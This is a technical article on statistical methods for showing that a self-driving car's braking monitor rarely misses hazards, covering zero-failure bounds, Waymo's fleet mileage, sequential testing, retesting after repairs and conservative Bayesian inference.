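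But this comparison leaves out the driving needed to collect the detection samples. At 0.0005 objects per kilometre, a car would have to drive 32 million kilometres to encounter 15,922 objects, far more than the direct test requires. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest using laboratory experiments for the detection data and public records for the objects. The experiments then have to reproduce the mix of objects, light and weather on the road, or the product of the two bounds won't apply to real driving. They say the example is an illustration and doesn't describe a realistic vehicle. They also concede that for poorly understood systems, brute-force testing may be the only way to find rare and dangerous combinations of conditions.

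The method also works for the braking monitor. Suppose observers record 100 hazards in 1 million miles of ordinary driving. The best estimate of the hazard rate is 100 per million miles, but the upper limit at 97.5 percent confidence is about 122 per million. At that upper limit, the monitor can miss at most about 1 in 12,200 hazards if misses are to stay within one per 100 million miles. Showing this, also at 97.5 percent confidence, takes about 45,000 hazards without a miss. That is 50 percent more than the 30,000 needed when the hazard rate is known, but the road driving required falls from 300 million miles to 1 million.

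### How far driverless fleets have driven

In 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, and 275 million seemed unattainable. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports on its safety page that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. RAND's imagined 100 cars would need more than two years to drive the roughly 50.7 million miles that Waymo added in that quarter.

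This total is larger than every requirement for injuries and crashes in the RAND table, and smaller than every requirement for deaths. It fell less than 4 million miles short of the lowest requirement for deaths, 275 million miles, and the fleet would have covered the difference in about a week at its spring pace. But 275 million miles are enough only if no crash was fatal, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It includes them in a category of crashes with "serious injury or worse", and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

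In that category, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 percent reduction. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The normal approximation would be unreliable for a count of 3, and Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals.

Three of its five cities had no such crash at all, and the rule of three shows how much each of these records is worth. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles put the 95 percent upper bound at 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, 21.1 million miles give a bound of 0.14, just below the human 0.17. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35, while the human rate is 0.22, so the clean record there does not yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers. (The zeros also depend on police reports, and Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until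 it obtains the report.)

Waymo calculates its crash rates per vehicle, whereas RAND's crash benchmark counts each crash once, however many vehicles it involves. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's per-vehicle rate with the per-crash benchmark makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes an independent July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. The institute found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes across 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, though its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher. The institute's president nevertheless warned that current data collection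 is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### What this mileage says about a monitor

These figures describe whole cars in traffic. Whether a crash happens depends on the main controller, the monitor, the fallback and how other drivers react, so a low crash rate sets only a loose limit on the monitor's misses. Suppose a fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with the braking monitor running, and no miss had led to a crash. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such crashes would be one per 91 million miles. If one miss in ten ends in a collision, misses could be as frequent as one per 9 million miles, which is 11 times the permitted rate.

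A bad monitor could also go unnoticed in the crash totals. At one hazard per 10,000 miles, this fleet would have met about 27,000 hazards. A monitor ten times worse than permitted would have missed about 27 of them and caused about 3 collisions. At Waymo's published rates, there would be roughly 180 crashes with injuries over the same distance, whoever was at fault. Investigators would have to trace each crash to its cause to find those 3 collisions.

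Infobae reports that some critics think the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works, because they compare new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old and have a distracted driver. If the critics were right, the fleet data would be good evidence about something very like the braking monitor. But Waymo notes that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these make up only about a quarter of all crashes. That is about one crash in eight, far less than the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than those built between 2018 and 2021. The newer cars presumably had emergency braking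 more often, yet the result was almost the same.

Changes to the software are a bigger problem. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each comparison. The Poisson bound still holds for the average rate, but that average includes versions that no longer run. If a new version of the monitor had run only in the most recent quarter, its 50.7 million miles without a miss would support a bound of one miss per 17 million miles. Zhao and colleagues show that the old version's miles count in full towards the new one only if the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. They suggest that a simple monitor might keep a car's failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts of its software change. They call this a first approximation, since each change to those parts also changes the failures the monitor must catch.

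The comparison also covers only city streets in places with little snow, so a monitor that fails on icy motorways could have a perfect record in this data.

A log of hazards would provide much more information about the monitor than a count of crashes. If the operator had recorded all 27,000 hazards and reviewers had found that the monitor caught every one, the bound on its miss probability would be about 1 in 9,100, close to the required 1 in 10,000. To build such a log, the operator would need a way to detect hazards other than the monitor, because a monitor cannot record the hazards it misses.

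## What changes when a miss is observed, testing stops early or the monitor is repaired?

If reviewers found that the monitor had missed one of a fleet's 27,000 logged hazards, the rule of three would no longer apply. The bound on the miss probability would rise from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 5,700. The operator might then want to collect more hazards until the bound improved, or repair the monitor and start again. Both are reasonable, but the usual formula doesn't account for either.

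### The bound with one or more misses

Once there are misses in the data, the argument behind the zero-failure bound needs one change. The assessor no longer asks how likely a monitor is to miss nothing, but how likely it is to miss k hazards or fewer, where k is the number observed. For n independent demands and a miss probability p, this is

P(at most k misses) = Σ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

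The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05. Statisticians call it the Clopper-Pearson bound. They also call it the exact bound because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation. When k is 0, only the first term remains, and the equation is again (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For rare misses, the bound is a fixed factor divided by n. The factor is 3.00 for no misses, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two, 7.75 for three and 9.15 for four. One miss therefore raises the braking monitor's test from about 30,000 hazards to about 47,400. (Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95 percent interval, whose upper end leaves only 2.5 percent above it. Its factor for no misses is 3.69, so it's worth checking which kind a report uses.)

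*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with many more misses. A camera component has to recognise stop signs, and the goal is 99.99 percent confidence that it overlooks at most 2 in 1,000 without warning the rest of the system. In a test on 100,000 images that all contain a stop sign, it must miss fewer than 149. A component exactly at the target would miss about 200, but the limit is lower to allow for luck.

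That calculation assumes that people labelled every image correctly. If 1 label in 1,000 may be wrong, the component must miss fewer than 64. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label led the testers to count a miss as a success.

A much smaller test could support the same claim: by the zero-failure formula, 4,601 images without a miss would be enough. But a component that misses 1 sign in 1,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 1 percent chance of passing this smaller test. It would almost certainly pass the test with 100,000 images.

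### The chance that a good monitor passes

Allowing a few misses gives a test plan more power, meaning a better chance of passing a good monitor, but the test has to be longer to keep the same confidence. For the braking monitor:

| Misses allowed | Hazards in the test | Chance of passing if twice as good as required | Chance of passing if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
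| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 4 | 91,500 | 52% | 99.7% |

A monitor exactly at the limit passes each of these plans 5 percent of the time. For a maker who believes its monitor is ten times better than required, the plan in the second row is probably worth the extra testing, because 58 percent more hazards reduce the risk of failing from about one in four to one in twelve. A monitor that is only twice as good as required would need a much larger test to have an 80 percent chance of passing, with about 194,000 hazards and up to 12 misses allowed.

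These plans only make sense if the people responsible will accept a monitor that has missed something. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers a reactor protection system whose regulator would not license software with a known fault, regardless of the statistics. One failure would raise the number of demands needed to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence from 4,603 to 6,636. But the regulator would not accept that longer test, so a single failure ends testing and the developers must fix the fault. The stop-sign component is different because it learned its task from examples. Its developers can't expect to remove every error, and a target of 2 in 1,000 already allows for some.

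### Why the stopping point matters

Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose they plan for 29,956 hazards and no misses, but the monitor misses one, so they extend the test to 47,400 hazards, where one miss is allowed. If a second miss turns up, they extend it to 63,000. They calculate each bound correctly, but a monitor exactly at the limit has several chances to pass. It passes 7.6 percent of the time with one possible extension, 9.4 percent with two and 10.8 percent with three. If the testers could keep extending the test indefinitely, the monitor would be certain to pass eventually, because the count of misses fluctuates and would at some point be low enough.

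Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee applies to one sample size, fixed before anyone sees the data. The guarantee no longer holds if the results influence when testing stops.

Stopping early for reasons unrelated to the results does not invalidate the bound. If the money runs out after 20,000 hazards without a miss, and would have run out whatever the results, the testers can still claim a bound of 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. They can also end a zero-miss test at the first miss, because the monitor has then failed and they claim no bound.

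### A bound that holds whenever testing stops

Testers who want to decide when to stop as results come in need a *confidence sequence*, a series of upper bounds on the miss probability, one after each demand. The bounds are calculated so that in at least 95 percent of repeated tests, all of them are at or above the true miss probability. Testers can therefore stop after any demand and still have at least 95 percent confidence in the bound at that point.

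One way to construct such a sequence uses an imaginary bet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, describe a gambler who bets that a probability is below some value u. In a simple version for a monitor, the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on each demand. Every hazard the monitor catches multiplies the capital by 1 + λu, and every miss multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). After n demands with k misses, the capital is

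W = (1 + λu)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (1 − λ(1 − u))ᵏ

If the true miss probability is u, the bet is fair, and if it is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). An assessor can therefore reject any u for which W has reached 20, and the 95 percent bound after n demands is the smallest u rejected.

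For the braking monitor, u is 0.0001. If λ is 0.9, the capital reaches 20 after about 33,300 hazards without a miss, only 11 percent more than the fixed plan needs. But a miss cuts the capital by 90 percent, and recovering it takes about 25,600 more hazards. With one miss the test takes 58,900 hazards, compared with 47,400 under a fixed plan that allowed for one from the start. A more cautious λ of 0.5 needs 59,900 hazards without a miss and 73,800 with one. Testers must either choose λ in advance or, like Li and colleagues, average the capital over all values of λ from 0 to 1.

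Not every confidence sequence suits rare events. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which deals with experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, gives a simple one that divides the permitted error δ among the looks at the data. The nth look gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval is then the observed rate plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

This width is the same whether misses are common or very rare. Testers using it would need about 2.4 billion hazards without a miss to show a miss probability of 1 in 10,000.

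An assessor may also want to know the strictest limit that the results support so far. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) addresses a similar question for a safety filter, with the aim of checking many candidate safety margins while the system runs. Certifying one margin also certifies every larger one, so checking them all doesn't raise the risk of a false claim. The same is true of miss probabilities, because a monitor that misses fewer than 1 hazard in 10,000 also misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

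Ray and Thakkar use confidence sequences to certify how often a program fails. Their tool, DiSE, divides the program's inputs into regions along the branches in its code. In some regions a solver can prove that the program always gives the same result, so these need no testing. DiSE samples the other regions and maintains a confidence sequence for each. The total uncertainty is the sampling error plus the probability of any regions neither proved nor sampled. The guarantee holds whenever the tool stops.

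One example of DiSE uses a simplified safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. The solver proves in one step that the monitor is safe on all other inputs, which make up 99.43 percent of those in operation. DiSE then samples only the remaining 0.57 percent, so each sample is equivalent to 176 from ordinary operation.

DiSE can need far fewer runs than plain sampling when failures are confined to a small region. In one test, the task was to determine whether an event's probability, about 0.0067, was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs however close the threshold was, while 200,000 runs of plain sampling weren't enough when the threshold was within 0.0005 of the true probability. Results were more mixed on 126 programs from a software verification competition. DiSE found the exact rate for 59 of them, and its median margin of error was 0.003. Plain sampling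 never found an exact rate but had a smaller median margin of 0.0005, using an interval that is valid only for a fixed number of runs.

Ray and Thakkar also calculate how much proof could reduce testing at the aviation target of 1 in a billion. Sampling alone requires 3 billion failure-free runs. If the solver can clear all but a thousandth of operation, that falls to 3 million, and if it can clear all but a millionth, to 3,000. (A confidence sequence would need somewhat more runs.) But the calculation assumes that the operational profile is known exactly, and the tool handles only programs that work with whole numbers. It could not handle 158 of the 601 programs in the original collection because they used features such as pointers or decimal fractions. It would not be able to handle a neural network that analyses camera images either, but it might handle the simple rule that compares distance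 with speed and triggers the brakes.

### Repair and retest

When a monitor misses a hazard in a test, its developers usually try to fix the cause and then test again. Suppose the monitor is exactly at the limit and none of the repairs makes any difference. Each attempt at the 29,956-hazard test has a 5 percent chance of success, so the chance of passing at least one of three attempts is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

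or about 14 percent. On average it would take 20 attempts and about 190,000 hazards to get such a monitor through. Anyone who saw only the final report would read that it had caught 29,956 hazards out of 29,956.

The remedy is to count the attempts and divide the permitted error among them. If the maker commits in advance to at most three attempts, each needs about 40,800 hazards without a miss to keep the overall risk at 5 percent. If the number of attempts is unlimited, the schedule from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* also works, and the first three attempts need about 34,900, 48,800 and 56,900 hazards. Dividing the error this way works even if the repairs make the monitor worse, because each version has to pass on its own results.

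Littlewood and Wright examine a rule that had been proposed for the reactor, under which the repaired software counts as new and has to pass the original test again. The rule was supposed to be conservative, since the software gets no credit for the demands it handled before the failure. They point out that it also leaves out the evidence from the failure itself. Software that fails very early in a test is probably of poor quality, and one repair may not change that.

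Littlewood and Wright suggest counting all the demands since testing began. With one failure, the total has to reach 6,636, so a failure on demand 1,000 leaves 5,636 to complete without another, more than the original 4,603. If the failure comes after demand 2,033, the second test is shorter than the first. For the braking monitor, this happens if the failure comes after about 17,500 hazards. Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter version, which requires a high probability of no failures over a given number of future demands. The retest is then longer than the original test, however late the failure came.

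The rule with the 6,636 demands is too lenient if we read it as an ordinary confidence bound. It extends the test after a failure, so a system at the limit would pass by the second attempt 1.6 percent of the time, not the permitted 1 percent. Littlewood and Wright derive the rule by Bayesian reasoning, in which only the total numbers of demands and failures matter. They also assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is cautious when the repair helps, as most presumably do a little, though there is no way to know how much of the failure probability came from the fault just removed. But a repair can also introduce a new fault, which the assumption doesn't allow for, and they concede that such a fault could make the software worse by any amount.

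For this reason, testing in principle starts from zero when a monitor is changed. The old test results describe the old program, and statistics alone can't rule out that the new one misses hazards that the old one caught. After a one-line correction, an engineer may be able to reuse some of the old evidence by showing that the rest of the program behaves as before. This is much harder for a neural network, because retraining it on the missed hazard can change its response to every other hazard.

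Replaying the old hazards is a useful check that the repair worked, but it can't replace a new test, because the developers have seen those hazards and adjusted the monitor to them. Kläs and colleagues require test data that nobody used to train or tune the component. So if the braking monitor fails twice, the third test needs a complete set of new hazards.

Li and colleagues propose another way to handle the cycle of testing and repair, designed for AI agents. They set aside the kinds of failure that developers have already seen and dealt with, and bound the probability that the next test reveals a *new* kind. They tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 session in 10 would reveal a new kind. If a system never failed, 29 tests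 would be enough to support a bound of 1 in 10. The method also relies on the probability of a new kind of failure never rising during testing, and a repair that creates a new fault would raise it.

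## How much testing can prior evidence replace?

Under the zero-failure bound, a repaired braking monitor has to catch another 29,956 hazards without a miss, even if its makers have built similar monitors for twenty years and never known one to fail. To take that record into account, an assessor needs to start with the probability that the monitor was good before the test and calculate the probability that it is good afterwards. From here on, "confidence" means the probability after the test, unless the text says otherwise.

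### Updating a belief about the miss probability

Suppose an assessor thinks a monitor misses either 1 hazard in 1 million or 1 in 1,000, and considers the two equally likely. The monitor then catches 1,000 hazards out of 1,000. A monitor with the lower miss rate would do this 99.9 percent of the time, and one with the higher rate would do it 37 percent of the time. The odds that the monitor has the lower rate therefore rise from 1 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 percent. After 5,000 hazards without a miss, the probability is 99.3 percent.

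In reality the miss probability p could have any value, so the assessor needs a *prior*, a distribution that spreads belief over all the values before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each value by the chance that such a monitor would pass:

belief after n hazards without a miss ∝ prior belief × (1 − p)ⁿ

The amount of testing required depends heavily on the prior. With the uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, the braking monitor needs 29,955 hazards without a miss for 95 percent confidence, one fewer than the zero-failure bound requires. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, the monitor needs only about 19,200.

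Statisticians use both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior to represent having little information, but the uniform prior gives the monitor a 0.01 percent chance of meeting the requirement before any test, while the Jeffreys prior gives it a 0.64 percent chance. Neither number is based on evidence about the monitor. Zhao and colleagues point out that this does little harm when there are plenty of data, because the data then outweigh the prior. But when a test produces few or no failures, assumptions made for mathematical convenience can determine the result.

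### The least favourable prior

With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor has to specify much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, the assessor states an engineering goal e, stricter than the required bound b, and a confidence θ that the system has met that goal. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that the system meets b.

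To see which prior that is, imagine a sceptic who may distribute the belief in any way that respects θ. A share θ has to go to monitors that meet the goal. The sceptic puts all of it exactly at e, because those are the good monitors least likely to pass the test. The remaining 1 − θ could go anywhere above e. Between e and b it would still count in favour of the claim, so the sceptic puts it just above b, where monitors fail the requirement but have the best chance of passing the test unnoticed. Bayes' theorem then gives

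confidence = θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Each hazard that the monitor catches multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 − e)/(1 − b). To reach a confidence c, the test therefore needs

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − e)/(1 − b)]

For the braking monitor, b is 1 in 10,000. If e is so far below b that it hardly affects the result, the requirement depends only on θ and c:

| Prior confidence θ | Hazards without a miss, for 95 percent | Hazards without a miss, for 99 percent |
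|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 51,400 | 67,900 |
| 50 percent | 29,400 | 45,900 |
| 80 percent | 15,600 | 32,100 |
| 90 percent | 7,500 | 24,000 |
| 94 percent | 1,900 | 18,400 |
| 95 percent | none | 16,500 |

A prior confidence θ of 90 percent removes three-quarters of the testing needed to reach 95 percent confidence, but only about half of the testing needed to reach 99 percent. When θ is about 49 percent, the method requires as many tests as the classical zero-failure bound, and with a lower θ it requires more.

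Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for deaths per mile. RAND calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) reduces this to 69 million miles given 90 percent prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but raises it to 476 million given only 10 percent confidence.

The goal e also has to be well below the bound b. The braking monitor's test needs 14,900 hazards instead of 7,500 if e is half of b, and 74,700 if e is nine-tenths of b, because a monitor at the goal then behaves almost the same in a test as one just above the bound. If the bound is stricter than e, the worst-case confidence is zero however long the test, because the assessor has given no reason to think the monitor is better than e.

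### Can anyone justify a θ of 90 percent?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as intended after long operation. The assessor should then lower this figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the records, and may raise it again if the system runs in simulation without failures.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, (n + 1)/(n + 2), a θ of 90 percent requires eight earlier monitors that have all been shown to meet the goal. If the goal is 1 miss in 1 million, showing this with the zero-failure bound takes 3 million hazards per monitor, or 24 million in total, and saves only about 22,500 in the new test. With a goal of 1 in 20,000, each earlier monitor needs only 60,000 hazards, but the new test grows to 14,900. This kind of prior is therefore practical mainly for makers whose earlier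 products have already seen long and well-recorded use.

The new monitor must also resemble the old ones, which is easiest to argue for a simple monitor that compares distance with speed. Zhao and colleagues use an example with safety channels that don't depend on machine learning and are simple enough to verify conventionally. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) is less hopeful about current vehicles. He cites research in which leading object-recognition systems detected only about 80 percent of objects, and describes existing safety monitors as far from perfect.

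Where there is no such history, assessors have to rely on expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad describe formal procedures in which experts examine the development and test records and say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. The American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150 used formal elicitation for quantities with little data. Such procedures make a judgement open to inspection and reduce some known biases, but θ has no true value for them to discover.

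Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible starting values. The choice makes a large difference for the braking monitor. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence reaches 95 percent after about 7,500 hazards without a miss. If the evidence supported only 70 percent, the same test leads to 83 percent, and if it supported 50 percent, to 68 percent. The assessor must also set θ before the test and not use the test results to adjust it, because that would count the same successes twice.

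### One failure can remove all confidence

The table above applies only while the monitor has missed nothing. After k misses, the chance of the observed result is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the sceptic chooses again where to place the prior probability. If a good monitor might have a miss probability of zero, the sceptic puts all of θ at zero. A single miss then rules out every good monitor, so the confidence falls to zero and no further testing can raise it.

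To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a floor below which p cannot lie. Zhao and colleagues use one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) bases a similar floor on the fatal software failures that self-driving cars have already had.

Even with a floor, one miss greatly increases the testing needed. If the braking monitor's goal is 1 in 1 million, its floor is 1 in 100 million and θ is 90 percent, one miss raises the number of hazards needed from about 7,500 to 99,600, compared with 47,400 under the ordinary bound with one miss. The sceptic can argue that good monitors miss so rarely that the miss almost certainly came from a bad one. Every tenfold reduction in the floor strengthens this argument and adds about 23,000 hazards, but setting the floor too high makes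 the result optimistic.

Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study of a vehicle safety monitor shows that the records of a failure also matter. The study bounds the probability that a run produces a miss or a false alarm. Its assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that the monitor makes no more than about 1 error in 9 billion runs, and wants 95 percent confidence in a looser bound. The model assumes independent runs, correct labels, and unchanged software in one fixed set of driving conditions, such as dry city streets by day.

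In the first scenario, the monitor makes no errors. In the second, it makes one after a long clean run, and the question is how many further runs without an error would restore the lost confidence. Four theorems cover the combinations of two choices: whether the log gives the type of each error, and whether the assessor can justify a floor for each type or only for the total. Without any errors, all four require the same number of runs. After one error, they differ enormously:

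| What the assessor has | Further runs needed after one error |
|---|---|
| Error type unknown, either kind of floor | Never more than about 9 billion for very long records |
| Error type known, a floor for each type | About 10 trillion, if the clean record was about 900 billion runs |
| Error type known, a floor for the total only | No number is enough |

The last row follows from the same argument. A floor on the total error rate still allows good monitors whose only errors are false alarms. If the error was a miss, the sceptic would place the whole share θ on those monitors, which could not have produced it. If it was a false alarm, the sceptic would choose good monitors whose only errors are misses. With a floor for each type, every good monitor has at least a tiny chance of causing either error, so confidence can slowly recover.

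An assessor who knows only that something went wrong can't reason this way, because every good monitor can produce an error of some kind. The calculation therefore gives more confidence to the assessor who knows less. The result can be far too optimistic, even though using CBI throughout makes it look cautious. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible division of the errors into misses and false alarms, and report the lowest. Two unlabelled errors, for example, could be two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

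Their bound is also hard to use for misses alone. Misses are part of the total errors, so the bound is also an upper limit on the probability of a miss per run, but most runs contain no hazard. At ten runs a second, the braking monitor completes 12 million runs between one hazard and the next, and about 20 during a two-second hazard. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 1 hazard in 10,000, the bound on all errors would have to be about 1 in 6 billion runs, with every false alarm counted as an error. Salako and Muhammad say that their method could be extended to bound misses and false alarms separately, and that their numerical targets are illustrations not yet linked to accidents per mile.

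### Predicting the next demands

The least favourable prior depends on the claim. A prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound does not generally give the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using it for both gives an overly optimistic result for one of them. An operator may also want to know the chance that the monitor will catch all of its next m hazards.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for any number of past failures and any list of intervals to which the assessor can assign probabilities. They compare the result with the uniform prior that Littlewood and Wright used. Under that prior, 99 percent confidence in surviving the next 46 demands requires 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that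 the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in 1 million, between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches these probabilities, the same confidence requires 46,861 demands without a failure. After one failure, the two figures are 9,229 and 52,320.

The assessor gives those three probabilities the same values in both calculations. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the smooth shape of the uniform distribution inside the intervals, and nobody had given a reason for that shape.

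This kind of prediction suits a staged release, in which a small fleet drives first and its record justifies a larger one. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study describes such a policy, confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed and named in 2022. At each stage, the operator uses CBI to find a lower limit on the chance of completing the next stretch of operation without a failure, and expands only as far as that limit allows.

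The braking monitor shows how this works. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that it contains no fault that could cause a miss, and says nothing about how bad it is otherwise. A special case of the 2025 result gives the chance of no miss in the next m hazards, after n without one, as the smallest value over all q of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Here q is the miss probability of a faulty monitor, which the sceptic may choose. Before any operation, the risk of a miss in the first stage could be as high as 10 percent. After 1,000 hazards without a miss, the worst-case risks are:

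| Next stage | Highest risk of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 100 hazards | 0.4 percent |
| 1,000 hazards | 2.6 percent |
| 10,000 hazards | 7.3 percent |
| Any number | 10 percent |

Only the ratio of m to n matters, so an operator who doubles the total exposure at each stage accepts a risk of up to 2.6 percent per stage, and one who adds a tenth accepts up to 0.4 percent. These limits can't be summed across stages, because each comes from a different worst case, and the overall risk was never more than 10 percent. An operator who starts small will probably discover a very bad monitor while few vehicles have it. But at one hazard per 10,000 miles, the fleet has to drive 10 million miles to encounter the first 1,000 hazards, and it needs some other protection during those miles, such as a human safety driver.

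In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation, a system that had run for some time without failure had a 50 percent chance of running that long again without failure. Here, the chance of continuing without a miss is at least 90 percent over any future period. The difference comes from the belief that the monitor may have no fault at all, which the first miss would disprove.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

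Several industries allow a new system to be justified by arguing that it is no worse than an old one with a good record. European railways ask whether the new system is at least equivalent overall, and American regulators of medical devices ask for "substantial equivalence". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that such rules don't specify how much the old record should count, so assessors tend to reuse all of it or none.

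Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the middle ground. It adds a second confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. The sceptic now divides belief among three possibilities: both versions meet the goal, both are just too bad, or the old one was excellent and the new one is just too bad. The third receives a share 1 − φ, and no amount of experience with the old version counts against it. If θ is 90 percent for the old braking monitor, and the goal is again too strict to affect the result, the new one has to catch this many hazards to reach 95 percent confidence:

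| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | No record for the old version | 7,500 old hazards without a miss | 100,000 old hazards without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 7,500 | none | none |
| 99 percent | 8,500 | 2,000 | none |
| 95 percent | 12,100 | 7,800 | 1,100 |
| 80 percent | 21,000 | 19,000 | 16,900 |

At 99 percent the old record is very valuable, but at 80 percent even 100,000 old hazards shorten the new test by only a fifth. Beyond some point, a longer old record increases the amount of new testing needed, because a sceptic can argue that only a near-perfect old version would explain such a run, and that the new version may have lost that near-perfection.

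In the 80 percent row, the new version needs 19,000 hazards on top of the old record, even though an assessor with 90 percent confidence in the old version's goal needed only 7,500 for that version. Zhao and colleagues explain that this assessor has no direct confidence in the new version's goal, only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. If the makers verified the new version as carefully as the old one, a fresh assessment may be quicker. For a retrained neural network, a φ of 99 percent would be hard to defend.

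Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the idea to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 80 percent confidence in the goal for each season and 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse situations make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones. With 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, and the benefit of adding winter scenarios levels off. The exact figures need checking, because the paper leaves out its proof and the basic formula, which should apply when there is no winter evidence, gives 82.7 percent rather than 84.4. The direction of the effect agrees with the table above.

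Popov objects to describing a car's safety by a single failure rate, since the rate varies with the weather, the road and the traffic. In his model, each condition has its own failure rate and its own uncertain frequency, so a drive without accidents can make the forecast worse. The braking monitor in the earlier example is a hundred times worse at night, with 1 percent of hazards at night and 1 miss in 50,000 overall. If 300 of the next 1,000 hazards occur at night and the monitor catches all 1,000, the assessor might lower the night-time miss rate by a quarter. But if night really accounts for 30 percent of hazards, the overall estimate rises to about 1 in 4,300, whereas an assessor who counted only the 1,000 successes would have lowered it.

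Popov shows with invented examples that CBI can be optimistic for this reason. Salako and Muhammad accept the finding but reply that CBI guarantees the worst case only for a given model and evidence, so an assessor who knows about distinct conditions has to include them in the model. That answers the mathematical point, but the assessor must then justify a set of beliefs for each condition.

### Does the prior carry the conclusion?

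The obvious objection is that the assessor has mostly assumed the result. In the main example, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and testing on 7,500 hazards raises them only to 19 to 1. A monitor exactly at the limit would pass that test 47 percent of the time, so the test alone gives only 53 percent classical confidence in the claim. The imbalance is greater for very strict targets, and Salako and Muhammad concede in their 2025 paper that CBI then needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

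Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to support beliefs strong enough for the most demanding targets still needs investigation. In their view, CBI removes the additional risk that a prior distribution chosen for convenience introduces unintended optimism. It also makes the assumption explicit, as one number that a regulator can challenge. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that CBI could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible if confidence in them is already fairly high.

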